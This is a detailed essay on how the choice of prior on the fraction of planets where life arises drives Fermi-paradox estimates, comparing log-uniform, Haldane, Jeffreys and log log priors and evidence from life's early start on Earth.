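Sandberg and colleagues derive the prior on $f_l$ from a model of chemistry, but they take the ranges for $f_i$ and $f_c$ from published estimates. Critics see no reason for the difference, since one could also model intelligence as a chance per species, or the lifetime of a civilization as a function of its population and resources. They also doubt that protein folding is a good guide to abiogenesis, because unknown catalysts may have made the necessary early reactions much faster. They conclude that if the range for $f_l$ also came from the literature, the probability of an empty universe would fall almost to zero.

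The table tests this by changing only the prior on $f_l$. All values are our own calculations.

| Prior on $f_l$ | N below 1 (alone in the Galaxy) | N below $10^{-10}$ (alone in the observable universe) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 10% | 0 |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 14% | less than one in a billion |
| Log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 | 26% | 0 |
| Log-uniform, $10^{-7}$ to 1 | 50% | 0.004% |
| Log-uniform, $10^{-10}$ to 1 | 64% | 0.9% |
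| Log-uniform, $10^{-20}$ to 1 | 82% | 33% |
| Log-uniform, $10^{-50}$ to 1 | 93% | 73% |
| Log-uniform, $10^{-200}$ to 1 | 98% | 93% |
| From the paper's log-normal rate | 52% | 39% |

The entries for the widest log-uniform priors are easy to check. N typically falls below $10^{-10}$ once $f_l$ is below about $10^{-13.5}$. If the prior covers $k$ powers of ten, the share of the prior below that point is $1 - 13.5/k$, which is 0.73 for $k = 50$.

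The critics are right about the observable universe. If the factor for the origin of life has the same range as $f_i$, from 0.001 to 1, the chance that we are alone there is exactly zero, because the seven lower limits multiply to $10^{-8}$. Extending the range down to $10^{-7}$, roughly what the literature gives without its lowest outliers, raises the chance to 0.004%.

The effect remains for the Galaxy, however. With a lower limit of $10^{-7}$, the average logarithm of $f_l$ is −3.5, which cancels the 3.5 from the other factors. The median of N is then 1, and the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy is 50%, almost the same as in the paper.

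The shape of the prior matters as much as its width. A log-uniform prior down to $10^{-50}$ gives a 73% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, but the paper's log-normal prior gives 39%, even though it puts about 16% of its weight on rates below $10^{-50}$. Its figure is lower because it puts half of its weight on rates above one event per planet, where life is common, while the log-uniform prior on $f_l$ puts only a fiftieth of its weight on values between 0.1 and 1.

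Equal treatment could also mean giving both factors the wide prior. Sandberg and colleagues gave $f_i$ a modest range only for simplicity. With the wide prior on both, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe would be about 62% (own calculation). Consistency alone therefore doesn't favour the critics. The result also depends on whether both factors get the range of published guesses or the range that the chemistry allows.

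The published guesses are a weak basis for a lower limit. One critic tried to check the seven lowest estimates of $f_l$ and $f_i$ in the paper's survey, was able to check six, and judged that the survey had misreported four. One figure combined several factors, and its author had inferred it from the absence of alien probes, which is an observation the prior should not yet include. Another was a fraction of all stars, not of planets with life. The critic found no scientific basis for any of the very low values but did not check the high ones.

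These errors affect the resampled estimates, which combine published values at random, more than the 52% and 38% estimates, which do not use the published values of $f_l$. Even without the errors, the resampled estimate for the observable universe depended heavily on a few extreme entries. The one for the Galaxy has a confidence interval from 27% to 52%, so it depends much less on such entries.

Leaving out the outliers also changes the result. The observable universe has about $2 \times 10^{22}$ stars, and Baak and Snoek mention published estimates that put N many orders of magnitude below one divided by that number. A log-uniform prior on $f_l$ extending down to $10^{-22}$ would give a 39% chance that we are alone in the observable universe (own calculation), the same as the log-normal that the critics reject.

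### Whether a plausible low value is enough

Defenders of the paper reply that the critics have the burden of proof backwards. Anyone who claims that an empty sky is nearly impossible has to put a confident lower bound on every factor, but a single factor that might plausibly be tiny is enough to defeat the claim.

This reply doesn't depend on the log-normal or the number 50. The six factors other than $f_l$ can't multiply to more than $10^{12}$, so if $f_l$ is below $10^{-22}$, N is below $10^{-10}$ whatever the others are. The probability one gives to our being alone in the observable universe should therefore be at least the probability one gives to $f_l$ being below $10^{-22}$. Someone who is 95% sure that life starts easily, but gives the other 5% to values that low, should give at least a 5% probability to our being alone (own calculation).

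How low the plausible values have to go depends on what counts as surprising. Suppose an event is surprising only if its chance is one in a thousand or less. With a log-uniform prior on $f_l$, the paradox then disappears for the observable universe once the lower limit is somewhere between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-9}$ (own calculation). To restore the paradox, critics have to be nearly certain that life arises on more than about one habitable planet in a billion. The poor evidence for very low values doesn't justify that certainty, because the evidence against them is also poor.

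Critics have proposed a complete set of more optimistic ranges. It includes moons, raises the lower limits of $f_c$ and $L$ to 0.1 and 1,000 years, and lowers that of $f_i$ to 0.0001. It also makes $f_l$ log-uniform from 0.01 to 1, on the grounds that life appeared early on Earth. These ranges give a median of 10,000 civilizations, a 6% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and no chance that we are alone in the observable universe (own calculation). Changing only the paper's prior on $f_l$ to the critics' range gives a 20% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy.

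Even in this optimistic model, radio silence is not very puzzling, though the absence of settlers is harder to explain. If 10,000 civilizations were spread evenly across a disc 100,000 light years wide, the nearest would typically be about 400 light years away (own calculation). We could pick up ordinary transmissions like our own only from within 59 light years.

Settlement also weakens the apparent agreement about the Galaxy. $N$ can be below 1 just because civilizations don't last, but settlers can outlast the civilization that sent them. The relevant number here is how many civilizations have ever arisen. Replacing $L$ with the Galaxy's age, about ten billion years, gives an estimate of that number.

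With $f_l$ fixed at 1 and the paper's other priors, that number is never below 1,000. With the literature-style prior, which extends down to $10^{-7}$, the chance that it is below 1 is about 4%, compared with 50% for N. With the paper's log-normal prior, the chance is 44% (own calculation, assuming that stars have always formed at the same rate). The prior on $f_l$ therefore decides the answer for the Galaxy too when the puzzle is about settlers instead of signals.

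Two readers of Lumina's article disagreed about how much the argument had achieved. One thought the paper dodged the real dispute. Instead of deciding between the optimists and the pessimists, it in effect gave each side a 50% chance of being right and declared the paradox gone. The other replied that this is still progress, because it is much easier to believe that one coin flip went against the aliens than that hundreds in a row did. That comparison is roughly right for the nine-factor toy model, where the point estimates made an empty galaxy about as likely as 144 heads in a row (own calculation).

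Both readers have a point. If informed people can't settle whether life starts easily, neither answer should shock anyone, and that is enough for the paper to dissolve the paradox. But the 38% chance that we are alone depends on a choice of prior and is not a measurement. About half of the prior's weight falls on the pessimistic side because the paper sets the median at one event per planet, a value that does not follow from chemistry.

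Some defenders would widen the prior further. They argue that its lower limit should be the probability that a complete microbial genome assembles by chance, since that is the only way we are sure life could arise. For a genome of hundreds of thousands of letters, that probability is below $10^{-100{,}000}$. If we expressed our ignorance of how life began as a log-uniform prior on $f_l$ with this lower limit, we would be 99.99% sure that we are alone in the observable universe (own calculation).

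## Which prior expresses ignorance

The log-uniform prior that leaves someone 99.99% sure that we are alone is meant to express ignorance about how life began. It seems odd that ignorance should produce so much confidence, but this results from the choice of scale.

The oldest rule for turning ignorance into probabilities is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. It works for a die because everyone agrees there are six possibilities. A continuous quantity has no agreed list of possibilities, so the result depends on how one describes the quantity.

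Suppose we know only that civilizations of a certain kind stay detectable for between 1 and 100 years. If every year in that range gets equal weight, the chance of a lifetime above 50 years is about 50%. But we could also describe these civilizations by the rate at which they fall silent, which is one divided by the lifetime and lies between 0.01 and 1 per year. A lifetime above 50 years means a rate below 0.02, so if we give equal weight to equal intervals of the rate instead, the same information yields a chance of about 1% (own calculation).

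In general, if $x$ has the density $p(x)$ and we switch to another scale $y$, the density becomes

$$q(y) = p(x)\left|\frac{dx}{dy}\right|$$

Changing variables from $x$ to $y = \ln x$ multiplies the density by $x$, so a prior that is flat in $x$ puts most of its probability near the top of the logarithmic scale. Lacki (2016) makes the same point in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* and considers the logarithmic scale reasonable for quantities that might vary over many orders of magnitude. The principle of indifference, however, does not determine which scale to use.

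### What each prior keeps unchanged

The usual repair is to ask which changes of description shouldn't matter, and then to look for a prior that those changes leave alone.

A log-uniform prior stays log-uniform when the units change, because multiplying a quantity by a constant only shifts its logarithm. It also stays log-uniform when we take reciprocals or powers of the quantity. In the example above, it gives a 15% chance of a lifetime above 50 years whether we apply it to the lifetime or to the rate (own calculation). Using this prior assumes that the quantity is positive and has no natural size.

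The Haldane prior for a probability $p$, named after the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, is flat in the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$, so its density is proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$. Swapping an event for its opposite only changes the sign of the log odds, so the prior stays the same. But it puts infinite weight near both 0 and 1, so we have to cut it off to use it as a distribution. If we stop at odds of $10^{100}$ to one either way, 49% of the weight is below 0.01, 49% is above 0.99, and 2% is in between (own calculation). Using this prior therefore means assuming that the event either nearly always happens or nearly never does. Sandberg and colleagues get almost exactly the same proportions for $f_l$ from their rate of abiogenesis.

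The physicist Harold Jeffreys proposed making the prior density proportional to $\sqrt{I(\theta)}$. Here $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information, which measures how well the data from a given experiment would distinguish neighbouring values of the unknown $\theta$. A smooth change of scale from $\theta$ to $y$ multiplies the information by $(d\theta/dy)^2$, so its square root is multiplied by $|d\theta/dy|$, the same factor that converts a density from one scale to the other. Two people who apply the rule on different scales therefore have the same prior beliefs.

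For a yes-or-no trial with probability $p$, the information is $1/(p(1-p))$, and the prior is

$$\frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The Jeffreys prior, however, depends on the planned experiment. If an astronomer plans to inspect 1,000 planets and count those with life, her Jeffreys prior is the one above. If she plans instead to keep inspecting planets until she finds life, the information becomes $1/(p^2(1-p))$, and the prior becomes proportional to $1/(p\sqrt{1-p})$. For small $p$ this is practically log-uniform, and it has infinite weight near zero. The prior changes even though she is equally ignorant about life under both plans.

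The table compares the priors and shows what happens when each replaces the paper's prior on $f_l$. All numbers are our own calculations.

| Prior on $f_l$ | Unchanged by | Chance of being below 0.01 | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | swapping the event and its opposite | 1% | less than one in a billion |
| Jeffreys, fixed number of trials | any change of scale, for that experiment | 6% | three in a million |
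| Haldane, cut off at odds of $10^{100}$ | swapping the event and its opposite; multiplying the odds | 49% | 43% |
| Log-uniform, $10^{-100}$ to 1 | change of units, powers, reciprocals | 98% | 87% |

The priors in the last two rows are exactly invariant only before one cuts off their tails. All four priors can reasonably be said to express ignorance, and someone who doesn't know which invariance matters for abiogenesis has no neutral way to choose between them.

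### Tegmark's argument

The physicist Max Tegmark, in a 2014 book that Lacki summarises, argued that we are probably alone by applying the log-uniform prior to the distance to the nearest civilization. He reasoned that we don't know even the order of magnitude of that distance, so each power of ten should get the same weight. The nearest star is about $4 \times 10^{16}$ metres away and the edge of the observable universe about $4 \times 10^{26}$, so ten powers of ten lie between them. If the distance could be anything up to $10^{100}$ metres, the chance that the nearest civilization is inside the observable universe is 12%, and raising the limit to $10^{1000}$ metres lowers the chance to 1% (own calculation).

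A log-uniform prior on the probability that a planet produces intelligent life is also log-uniform in the distance to the nearest neighbour, apart from a small correction if space is curved. If the probability is 1,000 times lower, one has to search 1,000 times the volume to find a neighbour, which means going ten times as far. The part of the universe we can see has roughly $10^{21}$ suitable planets, so it contains other intelligent life if the probability is above about $10^{-21}$. We have no reason to end the prior's range there. If the range runs from 1 down to $10^{-100}$, the chance that we have neighbours in that part of the universe is 21%. Tegmark also ruled out probabilities above $10^{-10}$, because neighbours that common should already be here, and that lowers the chance to 12% (own calculation).

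The argument is good against anyone who thinks company is nearly certain. Its weakness is that the chance of company depends on the far end of the range, which Tegmark can't derive from ignorance. Lacki shows what happens if the limit comes from physics. The observable universe has at most about $e^{3 \times 10^{122}}$ possible configurations, so a natural lower limit for the probability is about $10^{-10^{122}}$. With that limit, the chance of company is about $10^{-121}$ (own calculation). No discovery could overcome this prior, because it would always be more likely that the discoverers were lying or that we were hallucinating.

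### Lacki's log log prior

Lacki's alternative starts from why people disagree so much. Suppose intelligent life requires $k$ independent conditions, each of which holds half the time. The probability that a planet produces it is then $2^{-k}$, which is about one in a thousand for 10 conditions and $10^{-30}$ for 100. An optimist who thinks of a few conditions and a pessimist who thinks of thousands will differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. If we don't know the order of magnitude of $k$, then $k$ itself should get the log-uniform prior. Since $k$ is proportional to the logarithm of the probability, this prior is flat in the logarithm of a logarithm.

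A literal version would put infinite weight near a probability of 1, where the inner logarithm is zero. Lacki avoids this by adding 1 and uses a uniform prior on

$$\Pi = \ln(1 - \ln p), \qquad 0 \le \Pi \le \ln(1 - \ln p_{\min})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a suitable planet produces intelligence and $p_{\min}$ is its lower limit. With $M$ planets in view, we probably have company if $p$ is above $1/M$, so the chance of company is close to

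$$\frac{\ln(1 + \ln M)}{\ln(1 - \ln p_{\min})}$$

Lacki's formulas give this ratio as the chance that we are isolated, but his table of results correctly uses it as the chance that we are not. He takes $M$ to be $4.9 \times 10^{20}$, which makes the numerator 3.9. For the lower limit, he counts the possible arrangements of some system and supposes, as a worst case, that only one of them would work. His preferred limit, based on the number of possible genome sequences, is $e^{-4 \times 10^9}$. This makes the denominator 22.1 and the chance that we are not isolated 18%.

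The table shows Lacki's result for several limits, next to our own calculation for a log-uniform prior with the same limits.

| System that sets the lower limit | Lower limit on $p$ | Chance of company, log log prior | Chance of company, log-uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein shapes | $10^{-65{,}000}$ | 33% | 0.03% |
| Genome | $10^{-1.7 \times 10^{9}}$ | 18% | 1 in 84 million |
| Protocell | $10^{-4 \times 10^{11}}$ | 14% | 1 in 21 billion |
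| Biosphere of a planet | $10^{-4 \times 10^{47}}$ | 3.5% | 1 in $2 \times 10^{46}$ |
| Observable universe | $10^{-1.3 \times 10^{122}}$ | 1.4% | 1 in $6 \times 10^{120}$ |

Lacki treats the 1.4% as a lower bound because most of the universe's particles have nothing to do with whether intelligence evolves on a given planet. At the other extreme, he gets 47% by combining the protein limit with the largest number of separate chances for intelligence that physics allows. He concludes that the prior favours our being isolated but shouldn't make us confident of it.

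Evidence can also change the mind of someone who holds the log log prior. Lacki imagines a survey of ten billion planets that reports exactly one with intelligent life, and sets the lower limit on $p$ at $10^{-10^{100}}$. Under the log-uniform prior, the probability that $p$ is anywhere near one in ten billion would be about $10^{-10}$, even if the chance that a glitch produced the report were only $10^{-90}$. Under the log log prior, the probability that $p$ is in that range is about 95% with a much more realistic glitch rate of one in 100,000 (own calculation).

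This is an improvement, but the answer still depends on the limits. Changing only the lower limit moves Lacki's figure from 1.4% to 33% in the table. The base of the logarithm also matters, as Lacki acknowledges, because it represents how demanding each condition is. He suggests that a base of 4 might suit genomes, which have four letters, and 20 might suit proteins, which have twenty building blocks. With the genome limit, these bases would lower the 18% to 16% and 13% respectively (own calculation).

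A more serious problem is that the argument for the second logarithm also works for a third, because someone might not know even the order of magnitude of the order of magnitude of $k$. A prior that is flat in $\ln(1 + \Pi)$ raises the chance that we are not alone from 18% to 51% with the genome limit, and from 1.4% to 28% with the limit for the whole universe (own calculation). With the universe limit, each claim to know less has raised the estimate, first from $10^{-121}$ to 1.4% and then to 28%.

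### When the limits stop mattering

In a related calculation, Olson (2020) finds that wider limits on the prior would barely change his predictions. In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, he asks how often civilizations appear that expand from galaxy to galaxy. He cites Tegmark for a log-uniform prior on that rate, $\alpha$, and sets the limits at $10^{-6}$ and 10 per cubic billion light years per billion years.

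Olson uses the Self-Indication Assumption, as he later did with Ord, which gives more weight to scenarios with more observers like us. This weighting contributes a factor of $\alpha$ that cancels the prior's $1/\alpha$, leaving the share of space still unoccupied today, $e^{-\alpha v^3 s}$. Here $v$ is the speed of expansion as a fraction of the speed of light, and $s$ is a constant from cosmology, about 1,268 in his units. The integral of this expression over $\alpha$ from zero to infinity is finite, so the prior needs no upper or lower limit. The resulting chance that at least one expanding civilization is in view is $1 - v^3$, or 87.5% if they expand at half the speed of light.

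Without the extra factor of $\alpha$ from the Self-Indication Assumption, the result again depends on the limits. If we use only the fact that nobody has occupied our region, the chance at half the speed of light is 25% with Olson's lower limit and 5% with a lower limit of $10^{-20}$ (own calculation). People who reject the assumption therefore still have to choose a lower limit. Olson also notes that the calculation breaks down for very slow expansion, where it implies more expanding civilizations than planets.

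### The test of the opposite statement

The log scale suits rates and counts, but many multiplied estimates consist of yes-or-no steps. A simple way to test a prior on such a step is to apply the same prior to the opposite statement and see whether the estimate changes.

If the probability of a step such as "the treaty collapses" has a log-uniform prior between 0.01 and 1, its mean is 0.99/ln(100), or 0.21. A colleague who knows just as little might put the same prior on the treaty holding, which gives a mean of 0.21 for holding and therefore 0.79 for collapsing. Multiplying the means for six such steps gives about 0.0001 with the first approach and 0.23 with the second, more than 2,000 times as much (own calculation).

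The uniform, Jeffreys and Haldane priors pass this test, since each gives a mean of 0.5 for both statements. A log-uniform prior on a probability fails it because it puts much more weight on small chances of collapse than on small chances of holding. Someone who uses it needs a reason to think that the step, but not its opposite, may be extremely improbable.

Rates don't have this problem. The natural alternative to a rate is its reciprocal, the waiting time, and a log-uniform prior on the rate is also log-uniform on the waiting time. The factor $f_l$ is an intermediate case. It is a fraction, but Sandberg and colleagues' prior on the underlying rate makes a near-certain origin of life as probable as a near-impossible one.

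Lacki's prior favours tiny probabilities because it counts requirements. If it counted $k$ alternative routes instead, each open half the time, the total probability would be $1 - 2^{-k}$ rather than $2^{-k}$. If $k$ is log-uniform between one and a million, there is an 83% chance that the probability is below 0.001 when $k$ counts requirements, and an 83% chance that it is above 0.999 when $k$ counts routes (own calculation). Not knowing $k$ therefore leads to opposite conclusions depending on what $k$ counts, and we don't know whether requirements or routes are the right thing to count for the origin of life.

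### How people answer when they don't know

Most estimators choose a prior that feels right instead of deriving one from a rule, and the number they choose depends on the wording of the question.

In five studies published in 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people's estimates leaned towards giving equal probability to each case the questioner had listed. They suggested that people start from an "ignorance prior", which applies the principle of indifference to the list, and then adjust it too little. Knowing more about the subject reduced the effect, but experts in decision analysis showed it too.

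A toy example shows how much this could matter. Suppose someone believes on reflection that an outcome has a 5% chance, but their answer is a weighted average, with 30% of the weight on equal shares for every case and 70% on their belief. If the questioner offers two cases, the outcome and everything else, the answer is 18.5%. If the questioner splits "everything else" into nine cases, the answer is 6.5% (own calculation). The three priors that passed the test of the opposite statement don't prevent this. A step with a mean of 0.5 contributes 0.5 to the product, but if the estimator divides it into two steps that each have a mean of 0.5, together they contribute 0.25.

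Listing the paths to an outcome can also lower an estimate. In earlier experiments, people judged an outcome less likely once they learned the low probability of each path to it, even when they were told the total probability. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed those experiments in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* and found that a small group of people with extremely low answers had produced much of the effect. It may therefore reflect a misunderstanding of the numbers more than how people generally reason.

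The response format can have a far larger effect. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and experienced forecasters estimated the risk of human extinction. It also surveyed several hundred members of the public, recruited through Prolific. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) report the results in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the institute's research director. The public's median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The researchers then asked the same people again, this time showing them eight or ten events with known low probabilities. The medians fell to one in 15 million and one in 30 million.

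That is a 750,000-fold drop for the first question and a 600,000-fold drop for the second (own calculation). Karger thinks that people who give a low percentage often don't distinguish between 2% and one in 300,000. But the new answers aren't obviously better. When the researchers removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, in which case neither the percentages nor the odds measure much. The second format also appears to have asked for odds instead of percentages, so the examples may not explain the whole drop.

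The institute had not yet tried the new format on the tournament's experts and forecasters when Karger gave the interview, and their answers might change less between formats. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant for accuracy. But that gap was measured on questions with known answers, and it doesn't tell us how experts handle probabilities of one in a million. An earlier post by the institute, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, says that people treat tiny probabilities as zero until someone asks about them, and then give them too much weight.

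Expertise doesn't remove the effect of framing either. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed AI researchers and asked some questions in two ways. One version asked for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and the other for its probability by a given year. Consistent answers should fit on one curve, but the framing affected every prediction question. The survey team averaged the results from the two versions.

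### Using several priors at once

If neither a rule nor a person can supply a unique prior, one response is to use a set of priors instead. Robust Bayesian analysis repeats a calculation with every prior in a reasonable set to show how much the answer changes. Imprecise probability goes further and treats the set itself as the person's state of belief, so a probability becomes an interval.

The argument for using a set of priors is that a single prior can't distinguish knowledge from ignorance. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and someone who has never seen it may both give heads a probability of 0.5. With a set of priors, the first person's interval is narrow and the second person's is wide. A set also shows how much a conclusion depends on the choice of prior. For example, the log-uniform priors on $f_l$ in the previous section gave probabilities from 0 to 93% that we are alone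 in the observable universe. A reader who sees that interval learns more about the evidence than one who sees only 38%.

The main objection is that the interval may be too wide to guide a decision. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 100, and the probability of the loss is between 0.1% and 10%. The expected loss is then between 0.1 and 10 units, so the precaution is worth taking under some of the priors but not others. One can add a rule, such as preparing for the worst case, but in this example that means acting on the most pessimistic prior in the set.

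A very wide set can also stop its holder from learning. If it includes the log-uniform prior over $10^{100}$ powers of ten, one member will reject any detection of aliens that real instruments could make, and the lower end of the interval will stay near zero. The statistician Peter Walley proposed a smaller set for yes-or-no trials. After $m$ successes in $n$ trials, the probability of success on the next trial lies between

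$$\frac{m}{n+s} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{m+s}{n+s}$$

where $s$ sets how slowly the interval shrinks. With $s = 2$, it runs from 0 to 1 before any trials and from 0 to 9% after 20 failures (own calculation). This interval does respond to data, but someone has to choose $s$, and the lower end stays at exactly zero until the first success. The boundary of a set of priors is as much a judgment as the limits of a single one.

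Even so, a set of priors can be enough to answer a coarse question. The log-uniform priors on $f_l$ that reach down to $10^{-20}$ or further give different answers about whether we are probably alone in the observable universe, but none of them makes the probability of an empty sky as low as one in a thousand.

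## Whether evidence can overrule the prior

People who start from different priors usually reach similar estimates once they have enough data. For the origin of life, all the data so far come from one planet, our own.

There is evidence of roughly when life began on Earth. Zircon crystals show that the planet had liquid water about 4.4 billion years ago, and the oldest undisputed microfossils are 3.465 billion years old. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) also lists two earlier but less secure signs of life. One is carbon with an isotope mix typical of living matter, sealed inside zircons 4.1 billion years old. The other is an estimate, based partly on genetic data, that the last common ancestor of all living things lived about 4.2 billion years ago. Earth should stay habitable for more than five billion years in total, so life seems to have started early in that period. This may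 suggest that life starts easily and that $f_l$ is close to 1, but it does not by itself establish either.

### Carter's selection effect

The physicist Brandon Carter gave the standard reason for caution in 1983. Evolution took about four billion years to get from microbes to humans. If it usually takes that long, a planet where life starts late becomes uninhabitable before observers can evolve there. Observers would then find that life began early on their own planet even if life almost never starts. Carter first made the argument about intelligence, but *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) notes that it applies equally to the origin of life.

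Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, put the selection effect into a formula. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which life starts on an Earth-like planet. Let $\Delta t_1$ be the time within which it did start on Earth, and $\Delta t_2$ the time within which it had to start for us to be here by now. The chance of a start as early as Earth's, given that life started in time for us, is

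$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda \Delta t_1}}{1-e^{-\lambda \Delta t_2}}$$

In the case they call optimistic, $\Delta t_1$ is 0.2 billion years and $\Delta t_2$ is 3 billion. If the rate is high, the top and bottom of the fraction are both close to 1, and so is the chance. If the rate is low, both are nearly proportional to $\lambda$, which cancels and leaves 0.2/3, or 0.067. A rate of one origin per 100 billion years gives 0.068, and a rate of one per $10^{50}$ billion years gives 0.067 (own calculation). The early start therefore favours a high rate over a low one by up to 15 to 1, but it is almost no help in telling a low rate from a far lower one.

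The ratio of 15 is uncertain. If intelligence needs at least 3.1 billion years to evolve and life took up to 0.8 billion to appear, the ratio is only 1.1. It reaches 300 if life appeared within ten million years, but Spiegel and Turner stress that there is no direct evidence that it did. They also say their model probably overstates the evidence. If planets differ in how easily life starts, observers will mostly find themselves on those where it starts easily, so Earth's rate may be unusually high.

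### One date, several priors

In 2002 Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded from life's early start on Earth that life arises on an Earth-like planet with a probability above 13%, at 95% confidence. They used a uniform prior on that probability. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, replied that this prior had practically excluded small values before any data were considered. A uniform prior already puts 87% of its weight above 13% (own calculation), so the evidence of an early start had to add only eight percentage points to reach 95%.

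Brewer instead used a prior that is flat in the logarithm of the average waiting time for life. The likelihood peaks at roughly the waiting time observed on Earth, which he took to be 250 million years, and levels off above zero beyond about two billion years. This leaves infinite weight on long waits unless someone sets an upper limit on the waiting time, so the data alone can't provide a 95% range. He concluded that life might have started only once in the history of the universe.

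Spiegel and Turner compared three priors on the rate. A prior uniform in the rate and one uniform in the waiting time led to opposite conclusions, and the data barely changed either. The data did change the third, which was log-uniform from a thousandth to a thousand origins per billion years. Spiegel and Turner report an updated chance of 12% that the rate is below one per billion years, although their formula seems to give about 9%. If the lower limit drops to $10^{-22}$, another value they tried, the chance rises to 38% (own calculation). The evidence cuts the weight of each tenfold range of slow rates to a fifteenth, so extending the prior over enough of these ranges makes a slow rate probable again.

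The same update can be done for $f_l$. If we count only life that starts within the three billion years available, $f_l = 1-e^{-\lambda \Delta t_2}$, and the chance of a start as early as Earth's becomes

$$\frac{1-(1-f_l)^{1/15}}{f_l}$$

Multiplying each prior by this expression and rescaling it gives the following results (own calculation).

| Prior on $f_l$ | Chance that $f_l$ is below 0.01, before | After |
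|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 1% | 0.6% |
| Log-uniform, $10^{-100}$ to 1 | 98% | 98% |
| From the 2018 paper's log-normal rate | 48% | 6% |

Someone with the uniform prior remains nearly sure that life is common, while someone with the log-uniform prior remains nearly sure that it is rare. The second person's view doesn't change because even an $f_l$ of 0.5 implies that life usually starts too slowly to fit the evidence. A planet with an even chance of life in three billion years would seldom have it within the first 200 million. The evidence favours only values of $f_l$ very close to 1, and the log-uniform prior gives those almost no weight.

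The prior that Sandberg and colleagues used moves much further because it puts half its weight on rates above one origin per planet, most of them extremely fast. Dividing the weight on slower rates by 15 and rescaling reduces the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 39% to about 5% (own calculation). Their coin-toss prior is therefore easier to overrule than its width suggests.

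### Kipping's odds

In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, Kipping (2020) tried to get a result that doesn't depend on the prior. He compared only the two extremes: a rate so high that life starts almost at once, and a rate so low that it hardly ever starts. He also treated the time intelligence takes to evolve as unknown, whereas Spiegel and Turner had assumed values for it.

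His main formula follows from comparing areas. Let $T$ be the total time for which Earth can support beings like us, and let $t$ be the time from the first oceans to the first evidence of life. Suppose that intelligence evolves slowly. If life is slow too, all pairs of waiting times that fit into $T$ are about equally likely, and they form a triangle of area $T^2/2$. The pairs that match Earth's history fill a square of side $t$, because life started at some point within $t$ and we know the second wait only to within $t$. The chance of a match is therefore $2t^2/T^2$. If life is fast, only the second wait matters, and the chance is $t/T$. The ratio of the two is

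$$\frac{t/T}{2t^2/T^2} = \frac{T}{2t}$$

Kipping showed that this is a minimum, because the ratio rises if intelligence tends to evolve faster. He set $T$ at 5.304 billion years, which assumes plants will die out about 0.9 billion years from now.

Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, applied the formula to the new date for the last common ancestor. With $t$ at 0.204 billion years, the odds are 13 to 1, above the conventional threshold of 10 to 1 for strong evidence. The table lists his odds for each date and how they would change the 39% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. In the slow half of the 2018 prior, that chance is about 79%, so odds of $R$ to 1 reduce the overall chance to $0.79/(1+R)$ (own calculation).

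| Earliest evidence of life | Age (billion years) | Odds for a fast start | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils, Australia | 3.465 | 2.8 to 1 | 21% |
| Stromatolites (layered microbial deposits), Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 | 17% |
| Carbon in zircons | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 | 8% |
| Last common ancestor | 4.2 | 13 to 1 | 6% |

The odds measure how far someone should move from their prior, whatever that prior is, but the result still depends on where they started. Someone who gave a slow start odds of 1,000 to 1 should still give it odds of 77 to 1 after the strongest evidence in the table (own calculation).

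The last row is also sensitive to small errors in the dates. The odds fall to 8.7 to 1 if the last common ancestor lived 100 million years later than estimated, and rise to about 25 to 1 if it lived 100 million years earlier (own calculation). Kipping warns that the estimate is recent and may not survive scrutiny.

His other caveat matters more for the Drake equation. The odds concern what would happen if Earth's history started again, and Earth's early conditions may be very unusual. Sandberg and colleagues count most such peculiarities under $f_l$, so $f_l$ could be tiny even though life started quickly on Earth, if most of the planets they call suitable lack something Earth had. In that case, the early date is much weaker evidence against our being alone than the table suggests.

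### Whitmire's challenge

Carter also made a simpler argument that ignores the date. We could only find ourselves on a planet with life, so finding life here has a probability of 1 whether life starts easily or not. The two likelihoods are equal, so the prior doesn't change.

Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, argues that this mishandles old evidence, meaning evidence people had before they thought of testing the hypothesis. If a coin has landed heads three times, those results are now certain, but their likelihood for a fair coin is still one in eight, as it was before the tosses. Whitmire says we should likewise ask how probable life on Earth was before it began.

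He then reduces the question to two hypotheses, that life starts easily or that it doesn't. Chemistry determines how long life takes to start, while the Sun largely determines how long a planet stays habitable. Two timescales with unrelated causes are unlikely to be similar, so life should typically need either far less time than is available or far more. As a check, he looked at about 3,000 radioactive nuclides and found that only 38 have a half-life within a factor of ten of Earth's orbital period. He puts the likelihood of life on Earth at about 1 if life starts easily and below 0.1 if it doesn't. With equal priors, the probability that it starts easily is then at least 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91.

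That figure understates what his method implies. In the slow half of the 2018 prior, the typical chance that life starts on a planet is about $10^{-34}$, not a tenth. If we use $10^{-34}$ as the likelihood, our existence makes it practically certain that life starts easily.

Whitmire is right that old evidence can still count. Astronomers knew about the oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, and it still supported his theory. But the selection effect depends on why we are looking at Earth and not at some other planet, regardless of how old the evidence is.

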